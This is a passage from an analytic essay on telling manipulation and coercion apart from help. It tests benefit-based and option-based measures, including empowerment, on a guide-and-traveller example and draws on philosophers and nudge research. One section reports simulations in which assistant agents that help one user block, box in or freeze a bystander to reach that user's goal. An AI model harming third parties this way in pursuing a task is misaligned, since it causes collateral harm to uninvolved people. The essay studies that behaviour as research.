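| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her old tastes | 26 | 14 | −12 |
| The tastes she would have had without the app | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Her new tastes | 16 | 34 | +18 |

The arithmetic can't determine which row to use. The same numbers could describe a music teacher whose pupil gives up cartoons for the violin, and in that case most people would trust the pupil's new tastes.

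Carroll and colleagues consider the first two rows as possible baselines. Comparing people with how they were at the start implies that any significant change is harmful. But people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. Other researchers therefore try to estimate how people would have changed without the system. It isn't obvious what "without the system" means for a recommender, since the alternative could be random posts, chronological posts, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the system, and this baseline would treat that as normal.

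Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program that chooses the order of maths exercises would then count as manipulative, since its purpose is to change what pupils believe. A pupil can also meaningfully consent to that kind of influence.

They suggest asking people what they want to want. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. If the woman had asked for two hours of video a week, the app went against her wishes even though she now enjoys all eight. Her approval afterwards would be weaker evidence, because whatever changed her tastes may have changed her standards too. Her earlier answer isn't decisive either, since a child who hates practising might ask not to have violin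 lessons and be grateful at twenty for having had them.

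## Manipulation and nudges that benefit the target

Manipulation can pass a benefit test even when nobody disputes what the target wants. Suppose the traveller wants to cross the river, and the guide wants him to get across and knows that only the left bridge is still standing. The guide could tell him this, tell him the frightening story about the right road, or threaten to fine him for taking that road. The table compares each act to having no guide at the fork, under the same assumptions as before.

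| What the guide does | Chance of crossing | Benefit | Harm | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the truth | 90% | 1.10 | 0 | +1.10 |
| Tells a frightening story | 90% | 1.10 | 0 | +1.10 |
| Threatens a fine of 2.2 | 90% | 1.10 | 0.22 | +0.88 |
| Threatens a fine of 5 | 99% | 1.36 | 0.03 | +1.32 |

The story benefits the traveller exactly as much as the truth does. The heavier fine benefits the traveller more than either, because hardly anyone defies it. Giving harm extra weight doesn't change much. If harm counts double, the smaller fine still scores +0.66, and the story keeps its full score because it harms nobody.

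The two fines are still coercive, regardless of their scores. The story is more puzzling because it looks like manipulation, yet the traveller ends up where he wanted to be and loses nothing.

### Why harm is not the whole explanation

Philosophers call manipulation for the target's own good *paternalistic*. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, successful paternalistic manipulation would not be wrong at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people find that implausible, and few philosophers, if any, defend the view that harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation. Harm can still make manipulation worse.

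In one of the entry's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well have done the right thing on balance, but if an honest conversation would have worked equally well, it seems he should have chosen that instead. She ends up in the same situation either way, so the reason to prefer the conversation can't be that it leaves her better off. The guide's choice between the truth and the story has the same structure, with the two tied at +1.1.

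Someone who thinks that only harm matters could reply that such ties are artificial. A frightened traveller may stay nervous of roads for weeks, or find out about the trick and stop trusting guides. These are real costs, and a benefit test that stopped at the river would miss them. But they don't always occur. Suppose the traveller forgets the story by evening and never meets another guide. If the story still seems objectionable, the objection isn't to its consequences for him. (A stubborn defender of the harm view could say that the feeling is only a habit, learned from cases where manipulation did have bad consequences.)

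In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin argues against what he calls the Harm-Based View using the case of Mildred, who has dementia. She has an infection and won't go to hospital, whatever reasons her son gives. She often mistakes him for her dead husband, whom she would obey. So he waits until she calls him by his father's name, pretends to be his father and tells her to go, and she agrees. Gorin concludes that the son manipulated his mother without harming her or intending to harm her.

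This is good evidence that manipulation doesn't require harm. It is weaker evidence that harmless manipulation is wrong, because many people would forgive the son, and those who wouldn't may be objecting to the deception rather than to the manipulation. Deception is less likely to explain objections to the frightening story, since the guide says nothing false.

Massimo Renzo, quoted in the encyclopedia entry, raises another objection to helping someone this way. If I manipulate you for your own good, I am "still imposing my end on you", even if my end is that you get what you want. On his account, a manipulated person may also do what she has reason to do but for the wrong reason. That describes the traveller quite well, since he has an excellent reason to avoid the right-hand road (its bridge has gone) but avoids it because of a drowning in another country.

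### Whether an unwanted benefit is a benefit

Changing what counts as a benefit could rescue the benefit test. The draft essay *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine secretly arranges other people's happiness, including a love affair. Suppose you don't want a love affair right now, perhaps because you have a big project to finish, but a friend engineers one anyway and it turns out to be blissful. The essay argues that the affair was still not good for you. It defends a "veto power" view, in which things like love and pleasure are good for a person only if she is willing to have them, and she can also refuse to have them brought about in a particular way. For example, someone who is looking for love may still not want her friends to seat her next to a suitable man at dinner.

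On this view, if the traveller would refuse to let anyone frighten him onto the right path, the story's +1.1 disappears, and at best he gains nothing from it. This explains why a manipulated person might complain even when things went well. The essay makes sensible exceptions for surprise parties, which people would welcome if they could be asked, and for emergencies such as severe depression.

But it's hard to believe that the traveller gains nothing by reaching the far bank, since that is what he set out to do. The veto also rules out the wrong acts. A proud traveller might hate unsolicited advice and not mind a ghost story. The true report would then be worth nothing to him, and the frightening story would be worth +1.1. An observer who knew his vetoes would learn which kinds of influence he objects to, which is useful, but not which kinds are manipulative.

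### Barnhill's definition

A less drastic fix is to ask what manipulation usually does to people. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* starts from Robert Noggle's proposal that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks apply to them. For example, a seller bakes cookies before showing buyers round his house, knowing that the smell will make them keener to buy. Barnhill counts this as manipulation because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house. A baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window isn't manipulating anyone, because the smell is a good reason to buy cookies.

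Barnhill thinks this proposal is too broad. In one of her hypothetical cases, an adviser tells a president that invading a country will help him win re-election, and the president invades. The president's motive falls far short of any ideal, but the adviser seems to have informed him rather than manipulated him. Barnhill's explanation is that the adviser appealed to the president's self-interest.

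Barnhill therefore considers adding a condition that the target must end up acting against his best interests, which would build a benefit test into the definition. She rejects it because of a case in which a stubborn patient refuses heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of another heart attack. A nurse flirtatiously asks him whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes the medicine. Barnhill says the nurse manipulated him, and stipulates that taking it was in his best interests.

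Under her final definition, manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals in ways that are either *typically* not in the target's self-interest or likely not to be in the present context. The nurse's flirting meets the first alternative, since doing what a charming person asks is not generally a good way to make medical decisions. The second covers an adviser who secretly works for the president's opponent. The adviser stirs up the president's cold dislike of a rival. This dislike usually helps the president win, but the adviser knows that this time voters will notice it and turn against the president.

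An observer could measure what is typical by averaging the benefit over many acts of the same type. Suppose a quarter of the guides who tell frightening stories steer travellers to the standing bridge, and the rest steer them to the fallen one because a cousin runs an inn there. The average benefit is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1.1 = −0.55, so the type fails even though the helpful guide's own story scores +1.1.

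It is hard to decide what type an act belongs to. The helpful guide's story also belongs to the type of frightening stories told by guides who know the river and wish the traveller well, and stories of that type might average +1.1. Barnhill's examples suggest sorting acts by the weakness they exploit, such as vanity or unfounded fear, rather than by who exploits it. That seems reasonable, but the observer then has to know how each act influenced the target's mind before averaging.

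### Cohen's view that manipulation is often harmless

Cohen (2025) argues in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. The encyclopedia entry quotes him as saying that it is "not even typically bad". He believes it seems bad because people think of the most extreme examples.

Cohen's first chapter describes a woman's ordinary morning. She has set her alarm clock ten minutes fast to get herself out of bed sooner. When her small daughter refuses to change out of her pyjamas, the woman tells her that dressing faster than her mother would show she is truly grown up. The refusal makes the woman late, and she sends a slightly exaggerated account of the delay to a colleague who is easily offended. Cohen counts all of these as examples of manipulation. He also includes doctors who manipulate patients into accepting important treatment.

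In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen (2026) first argues that no single feature that would make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Every case could still have one such feature or another. He then argues that manipulation is so necessary to a good human life that it can't be bad in itself, because it works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where reasoning would fail or make things worse.

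If Cohen is right about which acts are manipulative, Barnhill's "typically" is in doubt, because the small kindnesses and evasions of daily life must far outnumber the frauds. But much of the disagreement is about what the word "manipulation" means. Cohen applies it to soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more easily, and many people wouldn't. The encyclopedia entry points out that people usually use the term to criticize the influencer, and that a neutral definition loses this part of its meaning. The working definition used here includes only influence that people usually find objectionable, so it would also leave out many of Cohen's cases.

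The nurse's flirting is manipulation on either definition, and it helps her patient. Barnhill and Cohen disagree about how common such cases are. If a positive score on a benefit test is supposed to mean that no manipulation took place, the test gives the wrong answer in every such case.

### Nudges

Governments, hospitals and employers have tried to influence people for their own good on a large scale. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler called a deliberate, non-coercive change in how a choice is presented a *nudge* if it is meant to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager might put the healthier food at eye level. An employer might enroll new staff in a pension unless they opt out. A surgeon might say that 90% of patients survive an operation instead of saying that 10% die, since some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival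 rate.

The surgeon's two sentences state the same fact, so a patient who believes either one will estimate the same risk. A benefit test does distinguish the two sentences. Suppose patients who survive gain eight years of life and those who die lose two, an average gain of seven years per operation. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| What the surgeon says | Patients who accept | Average gain per patient (years) |
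| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% survive | 80% | 5.6 |
| Both figures | 70% | 4.9 |
| 10% die | 60% | 4.2 |

Giving only the survival figure scores 0.7 years higher than giving both figures. A surgeon judged by this test would therefore do best to leave out the sentence that might put patients off, and people disagree about whether leaving it out is manipulative.

Patients also differ in ways the average doesn't show. A woman with two good years left might prefer to be sure of seeing her daughter's wedding in the spring, and for her the operation may be a bad choice however many years it adds on average. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two objections to manipulation. One concerns welfare. Manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake with their own, and those people usually know things about their lives that an outsider doesn't. Even someone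 who cares only about results therefore has a reason for caution. The other objection is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, which it can do whether or not they benefit.

In *Manipulation*, Sunstein counts nudges as unobjectionable forms of influence. Other philosophers think some nudges are manipulative, and a few think even manipulative nudges can be justified.

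#### Whether framing is unavoidable

Some defenders of nudges argue that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A surgeon has to describe the risk in some way, and even if she gives both the survival rate and the death rate, she must give one first. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. These defenders conclude that the surgeon can't be manipulating patients by choosing the influence that helps them, since she will influence them whatever she does.

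The encyclopedia entry replies with an example. Jones is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, making the rival late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones for bumping his rival on purpose.

The reply succeeds against the claim that whatever is unavoidable is innocent, but it is less fair as a comparison with nudging, because Jones harms his rival to help himself. Suppose instead that Jones sees a stranger absorbed in her phone at what he knows is her stop, and shoves her onto the platform just in time. She benefits, and the carriage was crowded anyway, but she might still reasonably ask why he didn't just tell her. A similar question applies to the surgeon. Some framing is unavoidable,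 but the surgeon could avoid choosing a frame for its effect on the patient by giving both figures and tossing a coin to decide which to say first.

The argument does make the benefit test harder to apply, because the test needs a baseline. If every arrangement of food influences what people eat, there is no cafeteria without influence to compare with. The same problem arises with recommender systems.

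#### Whether easy or open nudges manipulate

Another defence is that a nudge doesn't manipulate people if they can easily resist it or if it is done openly. A customer can reach past the salad for the chips, and an employer can explain the pension default in the letter that announces it.

Ease of resistance separates nudges from coercion, but much manipulation is also easy to resist. The heart patient, for example, could have said no to the nurse. The same influence can also be easier for some people to resist than for others. Gorin describes someone who tries to get a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that she will lose a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises the pleasures of drunkenness, which most colleagues could ignore more easily than she could.

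He also makes no secret of what he is doing, and Gorin still calls it manipulation. Barnhill makes the same point about guilt trips, since a daughter may know that her father is making her feel guilty and cancel her holiday anyway. So openness isn't enough to make influence innocent. It may still reduce the degree of manipulation, which Dowding and Oprea propose to measure with a "hypothetical disclosure test". The name suggests a test of what would happen if the influencer told the target what he was doing. An employee who reads that the company chose the default because most staff want a pension will probably stay in the scheme. The traveller might well laugh at the story if the guide admitted why he was telling it.

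Not every appeal to fear is manipulative, either. The encyclopedia entry mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which don't seem obviously manipulative even when smokers learn nothing new from them. The pictures may benefit smokers as the story benefits the traveller, but they show damage that smoking causes, while the drowning has nothing to do with which road is right.

### How large the effects of nudges are

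Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies, with over two million participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two thirds. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as setting a default, tended to have larger effects than changes to information.

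Mertens and colleagues also saw signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. Their corrected average was 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise a share of 50% to about 52%. The correction depends on assumptions about the missing studies, so 0.04 shouldn't be taken as exact, but the larger, uncorrected average is now hard to rely on. The effects also varied considerably between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average nudge has little effect.

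An influence this weak can still be manipulative. A rise from 50% to 52% could mean that the nudge changed the decisions of two people in a hundred rather than slightly influencing everyone, and for those two it may have determined whether they had an operation. Among ten million people, that is 200,000 decisions. A strong influence also needn't be manipulative. A true report that a bridge has fallen, for example, will turn back nearly everyone who hears it.

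A small effect weakens the case for a nudge. If the surgeon's choice of words raised acceptance by two points instead of ten, the average gain would be 0.14 years per patient instead of 0.7. Anyone who thinks the framing is slightly manipulative but justified by the lives it saves would then have much less benefit to weigh against the manipulation.

### Honest influence that does harm

The test also fails in reverse, because people can do harm without manipulating anyone. Suppose a doctor describes an operation accurately, and the patient thinks it over, agrees, and dies during surgery. Judged by the result, the doctor's advice seriously harmed her. Judging the advice by its expected result instead handles bad luck of this kind, because the operation was worth the risk when she agreed to it.

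It doesn't deal with every case. In the surgery example, a surgeon who truthfully tells patients that 10% die leaves them with an average of 0.7 fewer years than if she gave both figures. That loss exists in expectation before anyone has operated, and the surgeon may not know that the wording matters. In an example from Barnhill, the influencer knows that the target will lose something because of his words. A woman has embezzled money from her company, and over a weekend her father tells her repeatedly that what she did was wrong and that she should return it. She feels very guilty and gives it back. If all she wanted was to keep the money, he has left her worse off by her own goals. Barnhill doesn't consider this manipulation, because the guilt is appropriate.

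Treating a bad result as a sign of manipulation can also be insulting. The encyclopedia entry reports Sarah Skwire's criticism that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had written about manipulative selling, were too quick to suspect manipulation when poorer people bought things the two economists thought unwise. An observer using a benefit test could easily make the same mistake by entering their own idea of a good purchase as the buyer's goal.

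### What a benefit test can still be used for

Harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, so a benefit score doesn't show whether an act was manipulative, though it can help people decide how to respond to one that was. If a salesman and a nurse both use flattery, and the salesman's customer loses his savings while the nurse's patient avoids a heart attack, the difference in outcome matters a great deal to how serious the wrong was and what anyone is owed.

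The test is also useful for checking paternalists' claims to have helped people. Gorin describes two cafeteria managers who both place the food they want to sell where customers will come to it first. One promotes healthy food and the other promotes whatever has the highest profit margin. A benefit test can't determine whether either manager manipulates his customers, and it would be odd if the answer depended on which food he promoted. But only the first can defend himself by saying that he did it for their good, and he needs evidence that they ended up better off by their own goals. The defence fails if they didn't, even if he meant well. Even if they did benefit, he still has to explain why he relied on the placement of the food instead of putting up a sign to recommend it.

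## Change in the target's options as a test of helping and coercing

A benefit test can rank a heavy fine above a true report because it measures only how the traveller fares. Another kind of test measures what the target can do. Under this test, influence helps him if it gives him more options and coerces him if it leaves him fewer. This fits the usual examples fairly well. A neighbour who opens a door gives a woman a new way to go, and a robber takes away the victim's option of walking home with the wallet.

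### Empowerment

The best-known measure of this kind is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest mutual information an agent could achieve between its actions and its later states:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, $A$ is its next action or sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose $A$. If an agent has $n$ actions that each reliably lead to a different state, its empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits. Two actions that lead to the same state count as one. States that the agent reaches regardless of what it does add nothing, so a passenger whose driver picks a new town every day has no empowerment over where he goes, even though he sees many towns.

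Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, compare two agents locked in separate rooms, only one of which has a key. The key adds to its owner's empowerment even if she never uses it. *Effective empowerment* is the same mutual information under the policy the agent actually follows, so an unused key adds nothing to it. (Yang and colleagues say that the unused key does raise effective empowerment, but their formula doesn't bear this out.)

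*Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer in which empowerment and effective empowerment differ. A kidnapper puts Kathy in a shed and forgets to lock the door, but she thinks it is locked and never tries it. Kramer holds that she is free to leave. Her empowerment over whether she stays or goes is 1 bit, consistent with his view, while her effective empowerment is zero.

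Empowerment appeals to designers of helpful programs because it seems to avoid the need to know what the target wants, which is the hardest requirement of a benefit test. Yang and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024), who built assistants that try to raise a person's effective empowerment without modelling her goals. Shah and colleagues call an agent altruistic if it maximises another agent's empowerment and egoistic if it maximises its own. In their simulations, two egoistic agents joined by a tendon cooperated when they were about equally strong, but one dominated the other when they weren't. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius reversed the altruistic rule to make computer game opponents that try to minimise the player's empowerment.

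### Empowerment at the fork

Empowerment detects the guide's use of brute force but not his threat. The traveller at the fork has two actions, and each takes him to a different place, so with no guide his empowerment is 1 bit. It is still 1 bit after the guide tells the truth, lies, threatens a fine, clears a tree or tells the frightening story, because he can still take either road and the two roads still lead to different places, even if one carries a fine. If the guide carried him to an inn, his empowerment would be zero, since he would end up there whatever he tried to do.

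Effective empowerment does change, but by the same amount for all five acts. Each road leads to its own place, so the mutual information between the traveller's action and his later state equals the uncertainty in his choice. That is 1 bit when he splits evenly between the roads. When he goes left 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.469 bits. The drop of 0.531 bits equals his influence score.

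This follows from the formula for KL divergence. If the target has $n$ options and would otherwise choose evenly among them, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\text{even})=\sum_b p(b)\log_2\frac{p(b)}{1/n}=\log_2 n-H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the target's new behaviour. The first term on the right is his effective empowerment before the act and the second is his effective empowerment after it. An assistant that tried to protect the traveller's effective empowerment would therefore avoid telling him which bridge was standing, since the information would make him more predictable.

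The two figures differ when the target already prefers one option. Suppose another traveller prefers the right road by 2.2 and takes it 90% of the time. If the guide threatens to fine him 2.2 for using it, the roads become equally attractive and he takes each half the time. His effective empowerment rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, so by this measure the threat is help.

The result also depends on which later states count. Shah and colleagues' definition includes a "sensor", which picks out the features of the future that the agent wants to control. If the sensor registers only whether the traveller gets across the river, and the calculation uses his own beliefs, his empowerment starts at zero. This is because both roads seem equally likely to get him across. The true report raises his empowerment to 0.531 bits, so this version correctly treats information as a source of control, but the lie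 raises it to 0.531 bits too. An observer who knew which bridge was standing would put his empowerment at 1 bit throughout, because only one of the two roads gets him across.

### Whether a threat takes away an option

A few philosophers would accept that the threat leaves the traveller's options as they were. Thomas Hobbes thought that only physical obstacles reduce freedom, and Garnett quotes Hillel Steiner's more recent claim that neither threats nor offers diminish a person's liberty. A mugging victim, for example, can still keep her wallet because nothing physically stops her, though she will be stabbed for it.

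J. P. Day, Ian Carter and Kramer have a good reply to this, based on what Garnett calls *conjunctive freedoms*. Someone may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but not free to do both if the two places are far apart. In the same way, the mugger's victim can keep her wallet, but she can't both keep it and do the things that being stabbed would prevent.

Empowerment reflects this loss if it is calculated over a long enough horizon. Suppose each road leads to an inn, and the traveller carries just enough money for a bed. With no guide, he can end up on either road, with or without a bed, which makes four outcomes, or 2 bits. If the guide will fine him for taking the right road, he can't afford a bed there, which leaves three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. A longer horizon can also capture help. If a tree blocks each road and climbing over it would make him reach the inn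 after closing, clearing the left tree would raise the number of outcomes from two to three.

This works only if the threat has further consequences. A traveller who can pay both the fine and the innkeeper can still reach all four outcomes, although he may dislike the fine enough to do what the guide says.

A limit on costs makes the measure more sensitive. Shah and colleagues limit the total power of an agent's actions when they calculate its empowerment. The traveller could similarly have a budget that limits the average cost of his choices. Suppose his budget is 1.1 and he can also stay at home at no cost. Each road costs him 2.2 without a guide, so he can set out at most half the time. His best spread is to stay at home half the time and take each road a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits.

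| Average cost he can bear | No guide, true report, lie or story (bits) | Fine on the right road (bits) | Left tree cleared (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.58 |
| 2.2 or more | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

In the first row, the threat lowers empowerment and clearing the tree raises it, as expected under the proposal. But this result depends heavily on the budget. In the second row, where the budget allows an average cost of 2.2, all five acts tie again. The costs are also the traveller's own utilities, so the observer again needs to know what the traveller cares about.

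### Counting feasible moves

Engineers who work on robots and self-driving cars have a simpler way to measure options. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, start from a metric that counts how many moves one agent takes away from another. If $n_0$ is the number of moves the target would have had if the influencer had acted as expected, and $n$ is the number it actually has, the reduction is

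$$\frac{n_0-n}{n_0}$$

with a tiny constant in the denominator so that it is never zero. In their simulations, agents on a grid have seventeen moves each. They can stay where they are or travel one to four steps in any of four directions. The expected action is to stay put.

Locking a gate across the right road at the fork would score 0.5, since it removes one of two moves. All five of the guide's acts score zero. The trees make no difference because the traveller could always climb them. The metric measures the number of moves, not their value, so a road with a heavy fine counts as much as a free one.

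George and colleagues' own contribution is to apply the metric to groups. In one example, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed put, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores zero individually. Scoring them together shows the reduction in the second pedestrian's options. The same approach would detect the obstruction when two thugs stand side by side in a doorway and either one alone would have stopped the victim.

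### Assistants that reduce a bystander's options

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid to study what happens to other people when an assistant tries to help one person. It is a set of simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and bystander earn a point each time they reach a goal, which then reappears elsewhere, and boxes and walls get in their way. The assistant learns to help the user and gets no reward for how the bystander fares.

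They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference})-J_B(\text{learned})>0$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for slightly less. The reference is an assistant that acts at random. They compared two kinds of learned assistant. One tried to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and the other tried to work out the user's goal and help her reach it. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

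| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant pursues the user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both the lowest and highest rates occurred when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander because its movements got in the way. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would wander at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

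Both assistants had the same layouts, which is good evidence that the difference came from what each assistant was trying to do. This also fits a theorem in the paper. If an assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference does, by a total of $\eta$ over an episode, each such choice harms the bystander by at least $\delta$, and everything else the assistant does benefits the bystander by at most $\epsilon$, then the bystander ends up worse off whenever $\eta\delta>\epsilon$. The proof mostly adds up gains and losses, but it shows that the bystander's loss depends on the assistant repeatedly making such trade-offs, not just having the opportunity to make them.

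The other rates are harder to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so two assistants that differed only by chance would show a loss in about half of all layouts. Rates of 43% or 56% may mean very little, but 96% is hard to explain by chance. The generator also produced layouts in which boxes hem in the user at the start, so the rates don't measure how often help for one person would limit others in an ordinary office or street.

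Yang and colleagues also watched how the bystander lost its options in the worst layouts. One assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began the episode boxed into a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner. The bystander lost nothing compared with having no assistant, so the third case counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

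Their program doesn't calculate effective empowerment quite as they define it. It gives each of the agent's possible first moves equal weight, lets everyone move at random after that, and measures how much information the first move gives about where the agent ends up. This works better for present purposes, because equal weights would give the traveller at the fork 1 bit after all five acts, so a true report wouldn't count as a loss of options.

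In a further set of 110 layouts, the original kind of assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. An assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person's options.

None of these assistants coerced anyone in the usual sense, because they made no demands. They are more like someone who unintentionally blocks a neighbour's drive when parking. A measure of lost options is useful for detecting such harm even when nobody intended it, but it doesn't show that the influencer was trying to make the target do anything.

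### Threats, offers and the baseline

To detect threats, a measure needs to account for what each option is worth as well as whether it exists. It also needs a baseline, because an option can be worse only in comparison with something. Philosophers have argued about this baseline since Nozick's essay on coercion. He took it to be the normal or expected course of events, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains why that phrase is ambiguous. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but could be an offer when a drug company says it to a dying patient.

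In Nozick's own example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to spare him the beating if he performs a task. The proposal is an offer if "expected" means what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual. It is a threat if "expected" means what people may rightly expect of each other, because then nobody should be beating him at all. The influence score is wrong about the racketeer's weekly threats in a similar way.

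When the two baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the target would prefer. Michael Gorr argued that the target's preferences should decide in every case. But people would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that threatens to cut off customers who don't pay would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer's influential alternative compares how well off the target would be after refusing with how well off the target *ought* to be, which often means asking whether the influencer is proposing to violate the target's rights. This test classifies the slave and electricity cases plausibly. It has trouble with justified coercion, such as the enforcement of good laws, because it ties coercion closely to wrongdoing.

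The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes a different objection, from Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they normally are, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is the situation without the influencer's own contribution. The merchant's new price is an offer because customers would have nothing to buy without him, while the slave owner's proposal is a threat because there would be no beating if he were absent.

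Subtraction has trouble with people who owe others their help. Suppose again that the town pays the guide to clear both roads, but he tells the traveller that he won't move the trees unless he gets a tip. Without the guide the trees would still be there, so on Frankfurt's baseline he is making an offer. On Wertheimer's baseline it is a threat, which seems right, since the traveller is entitled to a clear road.

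### A test of each option's value

With a baseline in place, it is possible to repair the measure. The repaired version asks whether the influencer's act made any option worse. If $V_a(o)$ is what option $o$ is worth to the target after the act, and $V_{\bar a}(o)$ is what it is worth in the baseline, the largest loss is

$$L(a)=\max_o\;\max\big(0,\;V_{\bar a}(o)-V_a(o)\big)$$

Compared with having no guide, the threat lowers the value of the right road by 2.2, so the threat scores 2.2. Clearing a tree makes the left road better and leaves the right road unchanged, so it scores zero.

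Because the test examines each option separately, a gain on one can't hide a loss on another. Suppose the guide clears the tree from the left road and also threatens to fine the traveller for going right. Philosophers call this mixture a "throffer". Its total benefit to the traveller is +2.15, more than the +1.98 from the cleared tree alone. The option-value test still scores it 2.2 for the damage to the right road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also classes throffers with threats.

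The test leaves open whether "worth" means what an option would actually bring the target or what he expects it to bring. The table gives both versions and a third that counts only losses the traveller expects the speaker himself to cause. The table also adds two acts to the original five. In one, the guide threatens a fine he does not intend to collect. In the other, a passer-by truthfully warns the traveller about a fine the guide was going to collect anyway.

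| Act | Largest real loss | Largest expected loss | Largest loss expected from the speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guide tells the truth | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Guide lies | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Guide threatens a real fine | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Guide bluffs about a fine | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Passer-by warns of the guide's fine | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Guide clears a tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guide tells a frightening story | 0 | 0 | 0 |

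The first column separates a real threat from a warning, which neither accuracy gain nor deceptive regret can do, but it does not identify the bluff. The second column identifies the bluff but also wrongly flags the honest guide, because learning that the right bridge is down makes the right road look worse. Only the third column identifies both the real threat and the bluff without flagging anything else. Its criterion is close to Nozick's condition that the coercer must credibly claim that *he* will make the forbidden act less attractive. To fill in this column, an observer has to understand what the guide said and how the traveller interpreted it.

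Garnett describes a case that suggests the first and third columns are both worth keeping. A has put a chip in B's heart and can kill him by pressing a button, so B obeys A's every order. After five years the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for another five. In the second period B could defy A and live, so his real options have recovered. Garnett says this matters, but thinks it would be perverse to call B free, since all his acts are still coerced. He distinguishes blocked opportunities, which the first column roughly measures, from subjection to another person's will, which the third column comes closer to measuring.

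Even the third column can't show when a threat amounts to coercion. A fine of 0.1 would score 0.1 and raise the traveller's chance of going left from 50% to about 52%, and few people would say it coerced him. Wertheimer adds the condition that the target must have no reasonable choice except to give in. This depends on the demand as well as the threat. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice except to sign a contract, but may still have a reasonable choice to refuse if the demand is to commit murder.

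Allen Wood's definition has a similar threshold. As Carroll and colleagues report it, coercion leaves the target only one acceptable choice. Suppose the traveller finds anything worth less than −1.5 unacceptable. With no guide, both roads are worth −0.825 to him, so both are acceptable. The threat lowers the right road to −3.025, so only the left remains acceptable. But the true report lowers his estimate of the right road to −1.925, which also leaves him with one acceptable choice. Wood's definition therefore has to mean that the coercer restricts the choices themselves, rather than revealing that one of them was already bad.

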